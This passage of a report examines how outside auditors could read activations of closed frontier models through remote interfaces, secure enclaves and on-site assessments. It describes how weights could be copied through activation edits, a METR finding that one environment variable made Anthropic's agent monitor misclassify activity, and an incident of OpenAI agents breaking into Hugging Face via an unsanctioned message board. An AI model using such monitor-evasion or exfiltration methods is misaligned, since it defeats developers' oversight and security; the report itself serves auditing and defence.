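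For a closed model, a short list of commands has the advantage that the developer can check a layer number and a vector much more easily than a program. It also supports more tests than it might seem to. Swapping an activation between two runs, for example, needs no command of its own. If h_A and h_B are the activations at the same position in runs A and B, adding their difference during run B gives

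h_B + (h_A − h_B) = h_A

which is the swap. The server can do the subtraction itself, so the auditor doesn't have to see either activation.

Keeping the calculation on the server also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which the user's own computer has to receive the activations, edit them and send them back. NDIF was much faster at swapping activations because it made the edit on the server and returned only the resulting change in the model's output scores. In the published lie-detection example for vllm-lens, the server instead returns the activations from layer 21, and the probe runs on the user's computer. A developer that wanted to release only the probe's scores would have to move the probe to the server.

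### What the server sends back

The most important decision in the interface's design is what form the results take. The table lists four options, from most to least revealing, and gives the size of each for one layer of the illustrative model and a 500-token reply.

| What the auditor gets | Size | Main advantage | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 16 MB | The auditor can try new analyses later without asking | No reading test at that layer |
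| Projected activations, 256 numbers per token | 256 kB | The auditor can still train probes privately | Existing autoencoders, which need full-width activations; finding accurate steering directions |
| Scores from the auditor's own probe | 2 kB | The auditor chooses the question, and little data leaves | Looking for unexpected patterns; training an autoencoder on the auditor's computers |
| Scores from the developer's probes | 2 kB or less | Cheap, quick and easy to repeat on each new model | Any property the developer did not anticipate |

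Raw activations suit an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for, or whose probe gives puzzling results. Sharing them also keeps the auditor's methods private, since the developer sees the prompts but not the analysis. However, it risks leaking architecture, text and sometimes weights.

Projection reduces those risks, but somebody has to choose which 256 combinations of the numbers to keep. If the developer keeps the combinations that vary most, a rare but important signal may disappear. A random projection treats all directions alike, but on average it keeps only 256/16,384, or 1/64, of the squared length of any one of them. This is a serious problem for steering. If P is the projection and u is a direction that the auditor finds in the projected data, the server can convert it to full width as Pᵀu. With a random projection, though, the result would have an alignment of only about

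√(256 / 16,384) = 1/8

with the true direction, where 1 is perfect. The auditor should instead send the contrasting prompts and have the server compute the direction at full width, steer along it and return only the model's replies.

For an audit with a specific question, the best default is probably to run the auditor's own probe on the server, and to train it there if necessary. The main drawback is that the auditor can't inspect the underlying activations when something goes wrong. If a probe scores every reply high, the cause could be the model, a poor choice of layer or a fault in the developer's software, and the scores alone may not show which.

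A fixed menu is the easiest option for a developer to accept. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) describes an IBM tool that would suit this approach, because a configuration file specifies which internal states the tool reads or changes. The developer could write the file and let auditors choose from its entries.

But whoever writes the menu also decides much of what the audit can find. If its only lie probe was trained on models instructed to lie, a clean result would be little evidence about other kinds of lie, because Goyal and colleagues found that such probes transfer poorly to them. The evidence would be weaker still if the developer had used the same probe during training, since the model may have learned to keep its score low. A menu is useful for tracking a known property from one model to the next, but an auditor who has to judge whether a model is safe needs at least to be able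 to add probes to it.

An auditor can also combine these forms. For example, they could examine raw activations from ten harmless replies to choose a layer and check the software, then request only scores for the thousands of replies in the main test. They can rehearse the whole procedure for free on an open model through NDIF, although the probe will not work on the closed one.

### The proposed Evaluation Instrumentation Interface

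*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (ICML 2026) proposes a standard for this kind of access. Its Evaluation Instrumentation Interface would give evaluators "analytical signals" from inside the model without revealing the raw weights. The interface would run on hardware that protects data during computation, and an egress pipeline would limit how much an evaluator could extract. The proposal includes a threat model and three ways of dividing trust between the parties, intended to persuade as many developers as possible to take part.

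The proposal describes the secure hardware as ready for use and the interface as a concrete design that still "requires implementation and empirical validation". It calls for a pilot.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has published a similar architecture and tested parts of it. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the design would let auditors capture activations, steer the model, compute gradients for the input, and see which experts process each token in a mixture-of-experts model. In the trial, Pour Demain ran vllm-lens with access controls on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the secure platform, so they have a commercial interest in its success. The trial shows that the software can run, but it doesn't show whether the controls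 would stop a determined attacker, which is a much harder test.

A standard would save each auditor from negotiating a new technical set-up with each developer. But "analytical signals" could mean anything from full activations to a single score, so they would still have to agree on the form of the results. A pilot should test both sides' concerns. One team could use only the permitted signals to look for hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model, while another tried to extract the model's weights through the same interface.

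### Instructions that smuggle data out

An interface that runs any code auditors submit could let them copy the model's weights. Garçon, a system Anthropic built for its own researchers, lets them attach arbitrary code to a hosted model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes it unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, so each user needs a separate one. A company may accept the risk of theft when its employees run code, but not when outsiders do.

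NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list and blocks direct access to the weights. These rules are meant to stop users from interfering with each other on open models, whose weights are public, and would not be enough to protect a closed model. An auditor who can set the input to a single matrix could set one number to 1 and the rest to 0, which would make the output exactly one column of the matrix. Each token in a prompt can carry a different input, so 33 prompts of 500 tokens would be enough to copy a matrix with 16,384 columns without any operation that looks like reading weights.

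A closed-model interface therefore shouldn't let auditors both write values inside a layer and read the result there. The narrower commands of vllm-lens don't allow this, because they reach only the totals between layers. Even so, steered runs should return only text.

A limit on total data output offers a second defence. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, suggests setting the limit so low relative to the model's size that all users together would need months or years to copy the model. The illustrative model's weights take up 640 GB, so copying them at 100 MB a day would take about 17 years. That limit would allow probe scores for 25 million tokens a day, but raw activations from one layer for only six 500-token replies. It would not protect smaller secrets. Users could copy a single 16,384 by 16,384 matrix, which takes up 537 MB, in under six days.

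The developer can also review auditors' code before running it, but this takes time. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in a recent test of a Google model, ahead of computing costs. Restricting the format of a probe avoids most of the review. A linear probe is just a list of 16,384 weights and a threshold, so it contains no code to inspect.

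### Logs that reveal the auditor's tests

The developer's server receives the auditor's prompts, and if it runs or trains the probe, it also receives the probe or its labelled examples. Staff who read the logs would learn what the auditor suspects. They could then train the next model to pass the same tests, either deliberately or by accident, if the transcripts end up in its training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

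The developer can't switch off all logging, because its security staff need records to notice an attempt to extract the model. A reasonable compromise is to keep the time, layer, type of operation and amount of data for each request, and to delete the prompts and probes after the audit. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to delete them. Auditors can limit the harm if the developer keeps them by holding back some test cases until the last days of the audit and never reusing those cases.

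Bau suggests a neutral host that competes with neither side, starting with the National Science Foundation's service. This would keep the tests away from the developer, but it would put a closed model's weights on someone else's computers. Developers are likely to resist that more strongly than an interface on their own computers.

### Servers that cannot host hooks

The servers that handle ordinary customers may not be able to run hooks. McCann-Sayles and Verma explain that vLLM normally records the sequence of instructions for producing a token and replays it for each new token, which saves the processor from waiting for instructions. A hook is Python code outside that recording, so it doesn't run during a replay. vllm-lens therefore turns the recording off, which slows the model down. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning it off only for the layers that have hooks, but vllm-lens couldn't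 yet do this when they wrote.

For this reason, a developer would probably serve auditors from a separate copy of the model. The illustrative model's weights alone would fill the memory of eight 80 GB processors, and running it would require more memory. A separate copy also keeps auditors away from customers' conversations. Developers that use their own serving software would have to write the hooks themselves.

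The auditor can check that the hooks are working by steering along a large random vector at layer 40, with the model set to choose the most likely token each time. If the reply is the same as without steering, the hook isn't running.

### No known interface to a closed frontier model

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have announced an interface that lets outsiders read or change the activations of a closed model. NDIF describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as giving only black-box access, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* asserts that developers will not grant deeper access because they fear exposing trade secrets. A private arrangement could exist, since auditors and developers rarely publish their contracts.

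Developers have expanded other kinds of access. In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT, but according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the programme did not include the access to weights and training data that AI researchers had asked for. The programme helps academics use AI to speed up their research. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post, argues that studying the AI itself matters about as much and needs interfaces to model internals.

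Google DeepMind has come closest to this with a closed model. In August 2026, it announced a test of a Gemini Flash-Lite model with AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and other partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). The evaluators ran test questions on the model without showing them to Google or seeing the model's weights. OpenMined's software handled the submission, approval and running of each side's confidential code, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. An activation interface would need the same steps. But the published accounts describe tests on benchmark questions and do not mention activations, and *Double Blind Evals* leaves experiments that hide the model's architecture for future work.

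Garçon is technically the closest to what outside auditors need because it gives remote access to the internals of closed models, but only Anthropic's researchers can use it. NDIF and the Pour Demain trial give outsiders the right kind of access, but to open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for commercial developers to adopt their system while keeping the weights secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

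## Testing inside a secure enclave

When a test runs through an interface on the developer's servers, the developer's staff can read the auditor's prompts and probes, and the auditor can't confirm which software produced the results. A secure enclave is meant to solve both problems. It is a processor environment with hardware-encrypted memory that even the machine's operator cannot read. It can also issue an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies exactly which software the enclave is running. The developer can then load its weights and the auditor its tests onto the same machine without either seeing the other's material.

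Suppose an auditor has a lie-detection probe and 3,000 test transcripts and wants to hide both from the developer. As in the earlier example, the model has 100 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

The proof depends on unique secret numbers inside each chip. According to *Double Blind Evals*, the manufacturer burns in these numbers, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Intel's enclave technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor (GPU) to support enclaves, which matters because large models run on GPUs.

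Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an engineer who copied the memory would get unreadable data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the hardware also disables debugging tools inside the enclave, because they would let the operator watch or alter the program.

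Encryption would not help the auditor if the software inside the enclave simply sent the transcripts to the developer. The enclave therefore measures its software as it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. The firmware measures the operating system before starting it, the operating system measures the next layer, and so on up to the program that runs the model. A common way to chain these measurements is

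Mₖ = H(Mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(Lₖ))

where Lₖ is the k-th layer of software, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing any layer changes every later value, so the last value covers the whole stack.

The chip signs the measurements to produce the attestation report. The auditor supplies a random number for the chip to include, which shows that the report was not copied from an earlier one. The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The auditor uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so the transcripts can reach only that enclave.

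A measurement is a hash that identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. To learn that, the auditor needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file and therefore the same hash. The auditor can compile the source or ask someone else to. If the operator has substituted a different program, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. This check doesn't work for the chip's lowest layers of firmware, because manufacturers keep their source code private.

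The auditor and the developer then check the attestation separately, and each sends its secrets only if every measurement matches. The developer can send the weights in encrypted form beforehand and withhold the key until the checks succeed. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes such a system, in which the enclave decrypts the weights only inside its protected memory. Companies are also trying to standardise this step. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such standard from the company OPAQUE, but the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

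### Agreeing on code that neither side fully reveals

Enclaves originally protected a customer from the company that owns the computer. In an audit, the two users of the enclave also need protection from each other. This is easy if both can read the whole program. *Double Blind Evals* gives the classic example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that compares their balances, announces the result and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation, then sends in a balance.

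A model audit is harder because the code may be secret too. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, reveals the architecture, and the auditor's code may reveal what the auditor is looking for. OpenMined's PySyft software lets each side redact parts of its code. The redacted lines may call only operations on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays in PyTorch, a public machine-learning library. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave. The enclave checks the redacted lines against the list and attests to the result, so the auditor knows that the developer's hidden code can't leak the test prompts.

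Each side can also provide a mock version of its material. For example, the auditor might write and debug the test on a small fake model with the same inputs and outputs as the real one. Both sides must approve the final code before the enclave runs it, and they agree beforehand on who will receive the result. Whoever rents the machine gets no extra power except the ability to switch it off.

For activation tests, this method protects the auditor better than the developer. The developer's inference code doesn't need to send anything out, so blocking its network access is enough to protect the auditor. But the auditor's code has to return results, and simple arithmetic can hide a lot of information about the model in them. For example, the "score" for each token could be a number copied from its activation. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that the auditor's redacted code use only operations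 that don't leak the model's secrets, but when the inputs are activations, even addition and multiplication can leak those secrets.

A linear probe avoids most of this problem because the code can be public. The program multiplies each activation by the probe's 16,384 weights, averages the scores over the reply, rounds the average to one of 16 levels and returns it. The auditor hides only the probe's weights and the transcripts, so the developer doesn't have to know what the probe detects. The program can also limit how many probes the auditor may run. One probe's results for 3,000 replies total 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kB.

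### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial across two organisations took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined worked on it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an H100 GPU on Microsoft's cloud.

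With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest writing, checking and approving the computation. The trial showed that the procedure worked when neither organisation risked losing anything. Both sides could see the code and the model's architecture in full, so the trial did not test whether they could agree on hidden code.

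*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way for the public to check that the model behind a service is the one that passed an audit. The developer and the auditor load the weights, test code and test data into an enclave. The enclave runs the tests and publishes signed results in a public registry, where users can check them. The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested it with Llama 3.1, an open model. Like the 2024 trial, the prototype ran benchmarks and did not examine activations.

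*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced, for Google DeepMind in August 2026, an evaluation in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, the arrangement hid both the prompts and the replies from Google.

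This was an important step because a large developer put a commercial model's weights into an enclave alongside outsiders' secret tests, but it provides little evidence about activation testing. The evaluators collected only the model's replies, which AVERI's own staff decrypted and judged. *Double Blind Evals* doesn't report scores or running times, and its figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post.

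The protection was also weaker than the full design. Google's inference code used some proprietary operations, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the list of permitted operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Nobody outside Google could reproduce the enclave's operating system builds, because those require private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

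Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave meant to keep the prompts secret from Google. The arrangement still protects well against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log and later in training data. To cheat deliberately, Google would have had to subvert its own security product. But an auditor who suspects a developer of cheating should not let that developer verify the attestation. The auditor can check the chip maker's signature directly or ask an independent service to do so.

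### Capturing activations in an enclave

Pour Demain's 2026 trial of vllm-lens on GLM-5.1 used activations and ran in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the overhead from confidential computing, the general name for processing data in enclaves, at 33% to 38%. GLM-5.1 is an open model, so the trial put no secret weights at risk.

That overhead is much higher than the 5% to 7% reported for ordinary use of a model in an enclave. Most of the difference comes from turning off CUDA Graphs, which vLLM uses to record and replay instructions. vllm-lens has to turn them off because its hooks don't run during a replay.

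The computer's main processor sends the GPU one instruction per token with a recording and hundreds without one. In an enclave, the hardware has to encrypt all that traffic, but the GPU's own calculations run at nearly full speed.

The trial's timings separate the two effects:

| Set-up | Enclave off | Enclave on | Time added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 0.049 s (11%) |
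| CUDA Graphs off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 0.525 s (33%) |
| CUDA Graphs off, vllm-lens hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 0.601 s (38%) |

Turning CUDA Graphs off made the model about 3.6 times slower even without an enclave. It also made the delay from the enclave more than ten times longer, from 0.049 to 0.525 seconds, because it led to many more encrypted exchanges. The hooks added almost no delay. The slowest set-up took 1.72 seconds longer than the fastest, and the enclave accounts for about a third of that difference.

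These times appear to come from a different model, since McCann-Sayles and Verma give GLM-5.1's percentages separately. For GLM-5.1, the enclave added 6.7% in ordinary use and 33.4% with vllm-lens, so the 38% at the top of their range seems to come from the other model. They don't say how much GLM-5.1 slowed down with CUDA Graphs off, so the factor of 3.6 may not apply to it.

In November, OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for an event in Brussels, advertised "5–7% extra inference time" on a model of the same size, which matches the figure for ordinary use. An auditor capturing activations with today's tools should expect about 33% extra, so a week of testing would take a little over nine days. The extra time is unlikely to decide whether an audit goes ahead.

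Tests that replay saved transcripts should slow down less. The model has to run 500 times to generate a 500-token reply, but it can process all the tokens of an existing reply together, so the main processor sends far fewer instructions. The auditor could therefore generate the replies with CUDA Graphs on, then replay them with the hooks attached. This doesn't work for steering, which has to change the activations while the model generates the reply.

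Overheads also vary with the hardware and the task. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured overheads below 7% for most language-model queries on the H100's generation of chips, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Tinfoil (2026) found no public measurements for the next generation, Blackwell, before publishing its own. A study hosted by Phala, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, reports losses of 13% to 22% for ordinary models on a Blackwell chip, the B300, and up to 25% for mixtures of experts. The same software lost about 10% on a slower chip and 26% on the B300. Faster GPUs shorten the calculations but not the encrypted transfers, so transfers take up a larger share of the time.

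The slowdown is much worse for training. mohakchugh, in *GPU Confidential Computing*, reports slowdowns from 7% to 41-fold and describes training across several GPUs as far slower than running a model on one. An auditor who wants to fine-tune a model or train a natural language autoencoder should find out whether they can do it outside the enclave.

### Trusting the hardware and its host

An enclave's guarantees depend first on the chip makers. If a manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, or if secrets leak from a chip, attestations from the affected chips prove nothing. The firmware is private, but *Double Blind Evals* argues that this is less worrying because every customer runs the same version and an operator cannot alter it to target one auditor. CENSUS, a security company, tested the type of Google machine used in the double-blind evaluation. It confirmed that isolation and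 attestation worked as intended, but objected that some firmware's source code was unavailable and that vendor-run services add more parties to trust.

Physical access is a more serious problem. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone who can open a server can defeat its memory encryption by placing cheap devices between the processor and the memory chips to observe or alter the encrypted traffic. Some extracted the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker produce a valid attestation for software running outside any enclave. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

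These attacks undermine a common argument for enclaves. *Double Blind Evals* says that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, but the 2025 attacks suggest that a host with physical access could break it alone. The choice of host therefore determines who bears the risk:

| Host | What a dishonest host could gain from a physical attack |
|---|---|
| Developer | The auditor's prompts and probes, and the means to forge attestations |
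| Auditor | The developer's weights |
| Independent data centre | Both sides' secrets, though it has less reason to want them |

For most audits, it makes sense for the developer to host the enclave, because stolen weights would usually do more damage than stolen test prompts, and an auditor can write new prompts. If the auditor's tests are unusually valuable, or the auditor suspects the developer of faking results, an independent site with guards and cameras acceptable to both sides would be better.

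ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but finds that it still provides "significant defence-in-depth". Used correctly, it can hinder attacks by the host and by other customers on the same machine. An auditor or developer using an enclave should therefore still insist on a contract, a secure building and limits on who can touch the machine.

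### Flaws in the software inside

Recent breaches of enclave services had more ordinary causes. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes attacks around November 2026 on two companies that sell private access to AI models. At Phala, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the enclave was not protecting it. The attackers also needed to get into other Phala systems, including a monitoring dashboard.

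At NEAR AI, the enclave was working, but the software inside it had a flaw. The company used SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, which has a command for updating a model's weights. The command can run code contained in the data it receives, so it should require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI had not set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, to reach a weight-update command and run malicious code.

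Attestation cannot prevent an attack like this. It can prove that the enclave loaded the approved software, but that software may contain a flaw. Because the enclave measures each layer as it loads, code that an attacker injects later may not change the measurements. *Double Blind Evals* suggests that a model that tampered with its own weights or test environment would change the hash and stop the enclave immediately. Detecting such tampering immediately would require continuous checks on the running system, which ordinary load-time measurement does not provide.

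Public source code is not enough either, because reviewers can miss flaws in it. Outside reviewers had noticed in August that NEAR AI's commands needed no password, but missed the two steps that the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, also missed a weakness in the encryption of a service called Venice. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 audit of a component that several services share.

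An activation audit would add even more code, including hooks, probes and filters on the results. Even if the enclave hardware is ready, the November breaches show that a developer should pay for a security review of the whole set-up before putting a closed model's weights into it. The developer's engineers should also remove every feature the audit doesn't need, especially any command that can change the weights or load new code.

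### Models too large for one machine

The double-blind evaluation needed only one GPU with 80 GB of memory. The eight H200s in Pour Demain's trial have about 1.1 TB of memory in total, which is enough to hold GLM-5.1's 744 billion weights at one byte each but not at two. At one byte per weight, a model with three trillion weights would need at least three of these eight-GPU machines.

When a model runs across several machines, each machine needs its own attestation, and the connections between them need encryption. Someone watching the network still couldn't read the data, but could see when the machines exchange it and how much they send. Trask and colleagues warn that these timings might reveal proprietary information about a model and call for research on the problem. *Double Blind Evals* also leaves clusters of many machines for future work. The published trials therefore don't establish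 that the method works for the largest closed models, where outside testing matters most.

Some developers also use chips without this protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not support confidential computing as of October 2025, and that Anthropic uses several kinds of chip from different suppliers. A developer in this position would have to move the model to NVIDIA hardware for the audit. This takes engineering work and can slightly change the activations, because different chips round numbers differently. The auditor should therefore run a few hundred transcripts on both versions and check that a probe gives nearly the same scores.

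OpenMined and Pour Demain proposed a European pilot at the Brussels event. To settle the question of scale, such a pilot would need to run a closed model across several machines, with hooks attached, while a team tries to break into the enclave.

### What the approved results can reveal

An enclave runs whatever program both sides have approved, even one that reveals too much. If the program returns every layer's activations for each token, the auditor receives them all with a valid attestation, and the risk of a leak is the same as if the developer had sent the activations directly.

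The developer still needs egress controls, the rules and filters on what data may leave the enclave. These are harder to apply there because the developer isn't supposed to see the results. Staff who inspect each file before release may learn what the auditor is testing, so the alternative is to rely on automatic checks. The filter should therefore run inside the enclave as part of the code that both sides can read and measure. It can check the number of results, their precision and the total released so far, and block anything over the limit without showing the contents to the developer.

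## Testing on the developer's premises

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer's offices and computer systems for weeks or months. Raw activations, unreleased checkpoints and internal tools can stay in the building, so the developer can safely show an auditor more than it would send over the internet. But the developer decides who comes in, supplies the computers, can watch the tests as they run and reviews the report before publication.

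Outsiders first tested models on the premises of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but the first visits did not involve activations. Of the four pilots that OpenAI announced in November, only the one with Goodfire explicitly covers a model's internals.

### Why deep access is easier on site

Suppose an auditor has 3,000 replies of 500 tokens each and doesn't know which layer to probe. Recording every layer for every token would produce 4.9 TB for the illustrative model with 100 layers, and a cautious developer would not let that file leave its premises. On site, the auditor can write the file to one of the developer's disks, fit a probe to each layer, look at the mistakes, correct the labels and try again. The auditor leaves with only the AUROC scores for the best few layers, which keeps the model's depth hidden, and the developer wipes the disk.

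The developer also saves engineering work, because the auditor can use the internal tools the company's researchers already have, such as Anthropic's Garçon. These tools are too risky to offer remotely, but the risk is smaller if the auditor works under supervision on a company computer that cannot send files out. If a probe gives strange results, the auditor can ask the engineers where their code reads the activations, or search the training data for an explanation.

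Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, consider this deeper access the main benefit of embedded assessments. Remote access usually depends on passwords or keys that travel over the internet. Attackers often break into organisations with stolen credentials, and a leaked key can work for months. Charnock and colleagues suggest these risks may be especially serious for interfaces to logits, activations, fine-tuning and weights. On site, the developer can add company-managed devices, escorts and secure rooms.

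Other industries have long worked this way. In US patent cases, one side's experts can read the other side's source code on secured computers belonging to the side that owns the code. Every inspection is logged, and no copies leave. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable room and read-only access to the inspected bank's systems. Similar rules would suit an auditor who only reads activations. An auditor who also steers the model needs write access, so the developer would have to set aside a copy of the model that its customers and staff do not depend on.

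These measures protect a 4.9 TB file better than they protect facts an auditor can easily remember, such as how many experts a model has or how the company trains it. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems outside their assignment, and that employees may tell them things they would not put in writing. They recommend keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, screening what they take out, vetting them, and making them wait before they join a competitor. They argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

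The auditor also gives up some secrecy, because the developer can record every prompt and probe used on a company-managed computer. It again makes sense to hold some test cases back until the end.

### Access before the November pilots

Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested models through an interface shortly before release. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, the company said it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints and the final candidates. It named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as partners.

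Government testers have had trouble even with this kind of access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered models that the public could not use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw chain of thought, so that it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. This widened the range of models outsiders could test, but METR saw only text, not activations. Google has since let outsiders run secret tests on a Gemini model in an enclave, but they collected only the model's replies.

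Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. An auditor with full access to the finished model's activations would still miss both kinds of risk.

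METR carried out its first embedded assessment in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. For example, changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) caused Anthropic's software to misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

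### The Hugging Face investigation

The second visit followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, when the agents were using a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned to coordinate the attack. METR says that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes them.

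Working on OpenAI's premises helped the investigators. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could ask how the company had put the data together and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had gaps. But the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far more text than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

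Without the model, the investigators could not test activations either. If they had been able to run it, they could have replayed the saved transcripts and looked for signs that the agents recognised the attack as forbidden at moments when their written reasoning did not mention it. To prepare for the next incident, a developer needs to keep the exact checkpoint and the complete transcripts, including system prompts and tool outputs. It doesn't need to store activations, because running the same checkpoint on a complete transcript will reproduce them, apart from small rounding differences.

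### The September pledges and the four pilots

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier companies called for a controlled pace of AI development. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), embedded evaluators were to be the first step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host them on an ongoing basis. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

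Anthropic said in October that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. In November, METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI. So voluntary arrangements can lead to public findings that a company might not welcome.

OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The resources OpenAI lists are checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documents and conversations with staff.

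Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms for Goodfire and METR come from OpenAI's descriptions of the work, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Monitoring and debugging a training run; alignment | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests missed | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
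| People and time | Six people, four months | Interpretability researchers; length unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, researchers | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
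| Pay | Unclear; its general policy is to ask for a market rate | Unclear | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Two public reports | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some made public | Unclear | A public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Unclear | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

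Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It is a sensible place to look for misbehaviour because a model can earn rewards by cheating.

### Which terms cover activations

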